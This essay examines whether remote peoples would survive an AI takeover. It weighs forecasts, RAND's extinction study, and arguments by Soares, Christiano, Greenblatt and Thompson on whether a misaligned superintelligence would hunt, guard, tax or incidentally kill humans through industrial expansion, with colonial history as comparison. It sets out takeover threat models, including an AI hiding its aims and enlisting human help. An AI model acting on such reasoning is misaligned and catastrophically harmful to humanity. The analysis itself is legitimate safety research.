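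We can already check one of the tournament's forecasts about AI progress. Rosenberg and colleagues note that superforecasters expected an AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in 2035, while experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025, each solving five of the six problems. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters, who were less worried about extinction, were wrong by ten years.

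This suggests that the forecasts of extinction were also too low, since some teams had doubted that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time. The superforecasters who answered the later survey had put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.225 percent, and at more than four times that when they assumed AGI by 2070. But forecasters who were wrong about mathematics contests can still be right about whether an AI would search New Guinea. The institute says there is little evidence on how accurate anyone is over such long periods. In an earlier project that compared superforecasters with other people, the average question was open for 214 days.

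### RAND's report on extinction

RAND, which had studied ungoverned territories in 2007, published a report in May 2025 on whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and two colleagues hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They then tried to disprove this by examining three well-known dangers to humanity.

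Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that causing extinction would be "immensely challenging" but could not rule it out. Even a disaster that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. In the scenario that depended most on reaching everyone, the main obstacle was that some communities would cut themselves off from the rest of the world, so an AI would have to take further action against them after society had collapsed.

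Vermeer writes that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to aim at it, control the physical systems that could cause it, persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and keep operating once there were no people to maintain it. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report's conclusion that extinction would not be plausible unless "an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome".

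RAND studied only whether an AI could succeed, which is a question of reach, while the raccoon argument is about whether it would try. An AI that had to operate without people would face a problem like that of supplying an army. Colonial troops could burn a Maroon village but could not stay in the forest long enough to catch everyone. An AI that relied on human workers for electricity and repairs would lose both as it killed those workers, so it could not kill everyone until machines could do that work.

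Critics of the RAND report objected that a future AI need not limit itself to three dangers that people already know about. The objection is fair, since RAND was trying to predict the plans of something much more capable than its own researchers. But nobody can estimate how much effort a plan would take without being able to describe it, so the objection is a reason for uncertainty rather than evidence that pursuit would be easy.

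### Whether pursuit would become cheap

The later study included people who were more worried about AI, and several of them thought that killing everyone would eventually stop being difficult. One expected an AI to spend years winning public favour and developing the world before it attacked anyone. By then few people would live in inaccessible places, those places would be easier to reach, and the AI would know exactly where everyone was. Another thought that a very advanced civilisation that did not care about the consequences could cause extinction with very little effort.

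The closest historical test is the conquest of Africa after quinine, steamboats and machine guns had made the continent easier to enter. Poor districts still escaped close government because officials had to be paid every year. An AI that wanted only to kill remote people would be more like a government sending a punitive expedition than one founding a colony. It would have nothing to administer afterwards, so the expense of officials would not protect them.

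However, states did not attack everyone they could reach, even when expeditions became cheaper. The British could have marched against the eastern Lushais at any time in the 1870s and 1880s, but they did so only after neighbouring peoples had raided British territory. When pursuit costs less, a smaller gain would justify it, but there still has to be some gain.

### Whether unlimited time matters

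RAND's critics also argued that an AI could take power without killing many people, then kill the rest at any later time. They pointed to the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, which surrendered in May 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. The example understates the force needed, since the Dutch army had already been fighting for four days. But the critics are right that conquerors seldom have to kill most of a population to control it. An AI in secure control would have no deadline for dealing with the people who remained.

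Persistence ended some refuges. Palmares survived many expeditions before it fell in 1694, and Spain took about three centuries to put permanent garrisons in parts of the Cordillera. In both cases the government had a strong reason to keep trying. Much of rural Africa stayed thinly governed for generations after states could have reached it, because it did not become more valuable to them over time. Unlimited time therefore makes an AI more likely to succeed in killing remote people if it wants to, but does not give it a reason to want to.

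Small dangers could matter more to an AI that expected to last 10,000 years than to a king. Suppose there is a one in 100,000 chance each year that a remote people will do something that seriously harms a ruler. A king could sensibly ignore this. Over 10,000 years the chance rises to nearly 10 percent, and the AI might not ignore that.

### Survivors who might build a rival

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that people who have built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could build another if left unchecked. The second could be a serious rival to the first, even if humans alone might be no match for it. Soares thinks that killing everyone would be easier than monitoring people who were trying to evade the monitors, and asks why an AI would leave "clever antagonists" behind it.

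This turns harmless people into possible enemies, so it resembles the historical tests of raiding and rival claims. Britain attacked the peoples of the Black Mountain for safety and claimed the Shire highlands to keep Portugal out, though it expected little revenue from either.

Soares' argument is much stronger for a city of engineers than for a village of subsistence farmers. Building a superintelligence requires computer chips, a great deal of electricity and many specialists. The villagers' descendants might have all of these one day, but that would take generations, and an AI watching them would have plenty of warning. The team that compared remote people to raccoons similarly argued that only some humans would be an AI's rivals.

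However, a refuge can become a target because other people flee to it. Planters attacked Maroon towns partly because enslaved people kept escaping to them. If engineers and soldiers fled from an AI into the highlands of New Guinea, the AI would have more reason to go there. The people who had always lived there would then be safe only if it could tell them apart from the newcomers and chose to.

### Guarding people instead of killing them

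Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, disputes Soares' claim in the discussion below the essay. He agrees that a weak AI might kill people because it had no other way to be sure of winning. But he thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could use less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to less than one in a billion. Another commenter adds that several superintelligent AI guards for every living person would require few resources compared with the food and energy the people themselves need.

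Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has 1 trillion units of resources. It can guard the last remote people for 1 unit, which leaves a one in a billion chance that they will someday destroy 1 percent of its resources. The expected loss from that risk is 10 units, so the total expected loss from guarding them is 11. If killing them would take 20 units, the AI should guard them, and if it would take only 5, the AI should kill them. But if the AI would give up even 100 units, a ten-billionth of its resources, to keep them alive, it should guard them in both cases.

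Christiano concludes that an AI's slight preferences would matter more than the small amount of resources at stake either way. He points out that most human societies would spend over a trillionth of their resources, or about $100 a year for all of humanity, to avoid killing people they mostly don't care about. An AI might be similarly reluctant to kill people, but it might also slightly dislike them. Soares replies in the essay that giving an AI even a little concern for people is almost as hard as aligning it fully.

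The historical parallel is India's treatment of North Sentinel. India could easily land there but would gain little, so the islanders' fate depends on its attitude to them. Remote people under a very powerful AI would be in the same position, but without courts or campaigning organisations to influence it. The Maroon treaties suggest what a less powerful AI might do. Suriname made peace with the Ndyuka and posted a soldier among them because watching them took fewer resources than fighting them. If watching people took fewer resources than finding them all, an AI with limited means might make the same choice, at least until it became stronger.

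### Thompson's selfish superintelligence

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (November 2025), the economist Henry Thompson suggests that an AI might instead spare people because they could be profitable. Thompson imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc for making paperclips. Humans produce the zinc, are too weak to punish the AI, and have nowhere to flee.

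The AI can take everything at once or tax people moderately every year. Write S for what it gets by taking everything in the first year, s for what it gets in each later year from people who no longer have much reason to work, and T for the yearly tax. Thompson assumes that S is greater than T and T is greater than s. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the AI values next year's zinc compared with this year's. Taxing is better if

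δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. If the AI taxes, it gives up 60 in the first year and gains 30 in every later year, so it should tax if δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. He adds that it might want human zinc even if it could produce zinc more efficiently itself, because its time might be worth more on other work.

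In the Putumayo, rubber agents who expected to leave soon worked people to death. Thompson's model predicts this when the taker is impatient, so the case supports his emphasis on patience. But it also shows that being valuable can be very dangerous when the owner's agents plan less far ahead than the owner does.

Thompson's argument offers little reassurance about remote people, who produce almost nothing that an AI could take. If S, T and s are all zero, the AI gains nothing by taxing them and loses nothing by destroying what they have, so it has no economic reason to keep them alive. In another version of the model, people can flee to a rival AI, which restrains the first one because it would lose their output. The option to flee does not protect people who have never produced anything for the first AI, because it would lose no output if they left.

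In another version, closer to the situation of remote people, the AI has only one chance to take from people, who threaten to produce no more than they need to live. Thompson finds that a sufficiently patient AI will then pay in advance for larger output. A less patient one will ignore them, because its effort is better spent elsewhere than on stealing next to nothing. People who have nothing an AI wants to buy would also be ignored, which is the same argument Herbst makes about poor land.

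But Thompson's AI ignores people only because they cannot harm it. If the risk of leaving them alone outweighed the effort of killing them, it would kill them, and it would lose no output by doing so. Likewise, British troops lost no future taxes when they burned the Mahsuds' crops. Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from humans and harms them while pursuing other goals. He suggests that people might pay it to stop, but subsistence farmers would have very little to offer.

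Soares doubts that even productive people would remain valuable for long. He compares them to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car and which survive today largely because some people like them. If he is right, Thompson's argument protects miners and factory workers only until an AI can replace them using fewer resources than they need to live. They would then be no more useful to it than remote people.

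### What the two sides disagree about

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, and 11 who were sceptical. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters from the tournament. The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing with one another. The median sceptic's estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe moved only from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the median concerned participant's from 25 to 20 percent.

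The Forecasting Research Institute lists four main disagreements between sceptical and concerned participants: how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often it would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how well society would respond, and whether killing all living humans would remain difficult for an advanced AI. Each side could summarise the other's arguments accurately, so the disagreements were not simply misunderstandings. On the last point, sceptics cited rural Papua New Guinea and Iqaluit, a Canadian town of nearly 10,000 people that outsiders can reach only by air or sea. Concerned participants replied that being unable to imagine how an AI would reach such places was no reason for optimism.

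| Median forecast for 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI causes the deaths of more than 60 percent of people within five years | 1% | 32% |
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction unintentionally | 0.01% | 3% |

The two groups' forecasts differed by a factor of about 170 on existential catastrophe but only 32 on the deaths of most people, so part of the gap seems to come from different views about whether survivors would last. Rosenberg and colleagues warn, though, that the disagreement is about more than whether a very small number of people would survive. Both groups thought intentional extinction more likely than unintentional, so they evidently thought an AI's motives mattered.

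They also seem to have been imagining different AIs. Sceptics thought that machines would take longer to master physical work than mental work, which would limit an AI's power in the world. The median sceptic did not expect AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future until 2450, while the median concerned participant expected it in 2045. A sceptic who believes that an AI could not reach everyone in Papua New Guinea by 2100 may therefore be predicting how capable AI will be by then. The same sceptic could still expect a much more powerful AI to find everyone there easily in 2500.

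## Whether remote people would survive an AI that did not pursue them

An AI that never searched New Guinea could still kill everyone there by making the planet too hot, too cold or too poisonous to live on while it built something else.

AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* makes this argument in reply to the tournament's forecasters. AISafety.info accepts that many people would survive even a nuclear war, and that an AI might ignore remote people who posed no threat. But it argues that, while blast radius limits a bomb and people's immunity limits a pandemic, an AI that controlled the world would keep expanding its industry until it ran short of matter and energy in the solar system.

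The AI might cover the Earth's surface with factories and data centres whose waste heat would scorch everything else. It might capture all the sun's light, cool the planet to make its computers more efficient, or take the planet apart for raw materials. People can adapt to deserts and Arctic winters, but not to any of these changes.

### How quickly waste heat could build up

A rough calculation shows why distance would not help. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, so our waste heat adds little by comparison. Suppose an AI draws its energy from nuclear reactors, or from sunlight that it collects in space and beams down, and doubles its use every year.

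| Energy use, in terawatts | Share of absorbed sunlight | Years to get there, doubling yearly | Years to get there, growing 3 percent a year | Average warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1% | 6 | 139 | About 0.7°C |
| 12,000 | 10% | 9 | 216 | About 7°C |
| 120,000 | 100% | 13 | 294 | More than 50°C |

The warming figures use only the rule that a planet's temperature rises with the fourth root of the heat it radiates, and leave out melting ice and other effects that would change the result. A farmer in the New Guinea highlands might notice little for the first six years and be unable to survive outdoors seven years after that. Solar panels on the ground would add less heat, but the AI would have to put them where forests and fields are now.

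The argument needs several assumptions, most of which AISafety.info states. The AI must have uncontested control, or people or other AIs might stop it partway. Its industry must keep growing, and it must not care about humans at all. It must also do much of its building on or near the Earth. Even 3 percent growth a year would make the planet uninhabitable in about three centuries, so the speed of growth affects the date more than the outcome. But slow growth would give the AI more time to move its industry into space. Most of the dispute is about whether the AI would care about humans.

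### Why neglect used to leave people somewhere to live

Kings and colonial governors who left marginal land alone needed the same climate as the people who lived on it. They too relied on crops and rivers, so they could not have ruined the world's farmland without starving. After Spanish troops destroyed Tonglo, the survivors could still live deeper in the mountains. Comparing V with C means assuming that a place will stay habitable if the ruler stays out.

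*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that groups with conflicting goals, and even different species, have often reached outcomes short of catastrophe, and that humans and AI should be no different. But the human groups in such comparisons all needed a habitable planet. An AI might not, which is a serious problem for anyone who expects it to behave as states did. The comparison between species is less reassuring, because people have wiped out many species without hunting them, by clearing the forests where they lived.

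The nearest human parallel is the damage people do to distant places while pursuing economic goals elsewhere. From the 1960s Soviet planners diverted the two rivers that fed the Aral Sea, in Central Asia, to irrigate cotton. They had nothing against the fishermen who depended on the sea, but it eventually lost about nine-tenths of its water, and fishing towns ended up dozens of kilometres from the shore.

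Pollution can also reach people whom no official or trader visits. PCBs, chemicals that factories once used in electrical equipment, drifted north and built up in the seals and whales that Inuit eat. Inuit in Arctic Canada came to have more PCBs in their bodies than people in the country's industrial south. Industrial countries stopped making PCBs largely because the chemicals also harmed people and wildlife at home. An AI that needed neither food nor clean air would not have that reason to stop polluting.

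These cases are much milder than the one AISafety.info describes, because the fishermen could move away and the Inuit survived. But the cases still show that a distant economy can destroy a people's livelihood even when nobody in it wants their land, labour or taxes.

### Why sparing people might cost very little

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agrees that an all-powerful AI with no reason to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of its industry. But he argues in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that even a very weak reason might be enough, because keeping people alive would take so few of the AI's resources.

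He thinks an AI would mainly lose time by keeping people alive. It could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, then move people into them and carry on building. He guesses the delay would be less than a month, and very probably less than a year. Even giving people a whole star to live around would be a far smaller loss to the AI than the delay.

An AI that sets out later can reach fewer galaxies, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach, but the loss is slow. If each year of delay reduced everything it could ever reach by one ten-billionth, a month would reduce it by less than one hundred-billionth. That yearly rate is only an assumption, but it fits Greenblatt's guess that sparing people would use well under a billionth of the AI's eventual resources.

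He describes several ways to spare people, which differ in cost:

- Keeping the Earth habitable is the most expensive. He thinks it would probably delay the AI by less than a year and almost certainly by less than three, which is still about a billionth of its resources or less.
- Keeping people in shelters while industry ruins the planet outside would be cheaper.
- Scanning people's brains and running them as computer programs, or "uploads", might cost only a trillionth. Greenblatt counts this as death if the person would still object after thinking it over.

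Paul Christiano gave similar figures in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* and argued that guarding people would take few resources. He guessed that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing everyone, and that keeping the Earth livable would delay it by closer to a month than a year.

Soares argues in that essay that an indifferent AI would exploit the Earth rather than leave it alone and mine asteroids, because living things contain energy it could use to expand faster. From memory, he puts the energy in a square metre of the biosphere at about ten days of the sunlight that falls on it. A forest that no king thought worth taxing would therefore be useful to an AI as fuel, though the AI could burn it only once. Christiano calls this gain a rounding error compared with what the AI would lose by delaying, and on these numbers he seems right.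 But even a gain that small would be reason enough to use the biosphere if the AI put no value at all on people.

### Greenblatt's guesses about how many would die

Greenblatt estimates an 85 percent chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small reason to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that a small reason would not be enough. Multiplying 85 percent by 80 percent gives a 68 percent chance, which he rounds to 70, that the AI would have such a reason and that it would be enough.

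He raises this a little because an AI might care a great deal about people, or might not want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity. He adds two other ways people might die.

| Cause of death after an AI takeover | How many die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share die, and about 30% of people dead on average | 15% |
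| The AI wants people dead or drastically changed | 8% chance that many die | 4% |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | About 25% dead on average, if industrial expansion has not already caused extinction | 5% |
| All causes | About 50% dead on average | About 25% |

The average of 50 percent combines very different outcomes. The quarter of cases that end in extinction contributes 25 points. In the other three-quarters, he expects about 35 percent of people to die, which adds roughly another 25 points.

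These are one researcher's rough guesses, not based on any experiment or historical record. Greenblatt calls *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* "pretty low-effort" and its subject very speculative. When a forum's moderators featured the notes, he replied that he found it unfortunate that nobody had written something better to feature. In the comments, he later raised the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35 percent, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25 percent.

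The result depends heavily on the 85 percent chance that an AI would care even a little. One reader of Greenblatt's notes accepted much of his reasoning but could not put that chance above 10 to 15 percent. At 15 percent, the chance that a small reason exists and works falls from 68 percent to 12, and industrial expansion would kill most people in the great majority of takeovers.

Christiano's estimate was close to Greenblatt's. He thought an AI takeover would have about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people, according to a comment reprinted in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*

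He has since become more alarmed about how soon a takeover might happen. He joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026 and warned that most people could die if humans permanently lost control of a superintelligence (Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI新董事严厉警告*, 2026). In a Toronto lecture that November, he said an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room (Gibbs, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, 2026). He also called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026).

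In the same lecture, Christiano said that many people might die during the takeover, or shortly afterwards if it proved impossible to maintain "a habitable environment". Remote people might escape the fighting, but a ruined climate would still affect them.

### Whether slight concern would be enough

An AI that slightly preferred a world with people in it might not leave them even a billionth of its resources, though that could be an entire galaxy. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes argued that caring slightly about something doesn't imply giving it a small share of resources. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys peaches rather than spending 1 percent of his money on apples. The AI might likewise give every galaxy to something it preferred more.

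Another commenter estimated how much computation an AI that wanted it would give up by keeping one person alive. The estimate assumes that a person needs 100 times their own weight in supporting matter. If the AI turned that matter into the best possible computer, it could do as much computing in one second as all of today's computers do in about 3 billion years. The absolute loss might therefore be very large, although the estimate relies on a speculative limit to how good computers can get.

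Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring. Suppose an AI can reach a billion galaxies and would lose one by sparing humanity. If it cares slightly about people in the sense that it would give up a billionth of whatever it has for them, it will spare them, but if it values humanity at a thousandth of a galaxy, it will not, however many galaxies it can reach.

He thinks the first kind is fairly natural, because people often behave that way. He suggests that even people who try to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. His critics answered that this is a quirk of human minds that a superintelligence need not share. Greenblatt concedes that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not spare anyone.

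India gives up little by protecting North Sentinel, and it does so. But it is building on Great Nicobar, which is only about 0.03 percent of India's land, because the site is so valuable in absolute terms. A government that makes some small sacrifices may therefore still refuse others that are small as a share of what it has.

An AI might also have a slight preference for sparing people and never act on it. Greenblatt observes that human organisations are very bad at pursuing tiny goals that need few resources but are unrelated to their main work. He thinks an AI might do better during a huge industrial expansion, but he includes this kind of failure in his 20 percent. Brazil's 25-year effort to mark out the Kawahiva's land shows how slowly a government can act on a goal it officially accepts.

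Christiano and Soares disagree about whether an AI would have the right kind of concern for people. Christiano argues that humans, the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, devote more than a millionth of their resources to the wishes of weaker creatures. Developers train AIs to imitate humans and to behave kindly towards them. He therefore finds it odd to be confident that an AI would care less than a trillionth as much about people as about everything else.

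Soares replies that most of the many ways an AI could care about people would not keep them alive and well. It might grant foolish wishes that ruined them, or change them into something it liked better. Christiano answers that someone trying to help a creature would normally try something else if the creature hated the help. The exchange led Soares to take a little more seriously the possibility that an AI would keep people and alter them instead of killing them.

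An AI that cared nothing for people might still save them in exchange for something it wanted. It might one day meet aliens who valued humanity and would reward it for keeping people alive, or it might act on a guess about what distant civilisations want, hoping that they are doing the same for its goals. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* argues that several theories of rational choice would give a misaligned superintelligence some reason to preserve humanity. Greenblatt relies on this kind of trade somewhat more than on kindness. Critics reply that a trading partner might prefer people frozen, scanned or kept in a zoo. The argument from trade is the weakest part of his case, because nobody knows whether such a partner exists.

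### AIs that could not afford to wait

The estimate that an AI would give up little by sparing people also assumes that the AI is patient and has no rivals. An AI that valued next year's resources 10 percent less than this year's would lose nearly 1 percent of everything by waiting a month, about a billion times what a patient AI would lose on the earlier assumption. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI would be less likely to take over, since it would care less about the distant future and be more willing to accept a deal from humans.

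Competition could make waiting much riskier for an AI. Suppose two AIs of equal size are racing to expand, and each doubles its industry every month. If one pauses for a month to build shelters, the two together lose almost nothing, but its rival ends the month twice as large and may be able to destroy it.

Christiano considered this kind of conflict the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares expects such fights to be short because one AI would soon gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the winner could be generous, though he doubts it would want to be.

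Rivalry similarly ended Britain's neglect of the Shire highlands. But competing AIs could agree to pause at the same time so that none fell behind, much as African governments agreed to respect one another's borders. Greenblatt thinks competition would doom people only if the AIs could not coordinate, and very capable AIs might be better at coordinating than governments. They would still have to care enough about keeping people alive to propose a pause.

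### What remoteness would still change

Living far from cities could protect people from part of the danger. If an AI released a disease or started a nuclear war to gain power, remote people would be among the most likely to survive. Their remoteness would help them most if the takeover then failed, because the AI would not go on to ruin the planet.

Greenblatt's original figures give a rough limit to this advantage. He expects about 50 percent of people to die from all causes, and about 30 percent from industrial expansion alone. A person whose remoteness protected them from everything except industrial expansion would reduce their risk from about 50 percent to about 30 percent. Remoteness would not reduce it further, because the remaining danger depends on what the AI wants.

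No-contact policies already make some peoples' survival depend on a powerful government's motives. But India can protect the Sentinelese by keeping boats away from their island. To protect remote peoples, an AI would have to limit its industry across the whole planet or rescue them from the effects of that industry.

Remote people could be harder to rescue than anyone else. An AI that planned to ruin the Earth and put humanity in shelters would have to find every uncontacted group in the Amazon and move them, probably against their will. If it cared only slightly, it might save the billions of people who were easy to find and miss the rest. The Sentinelese could go on living as they do only if the AI chose the most demanding of Greenblatt's options and kept the Earth habitable.
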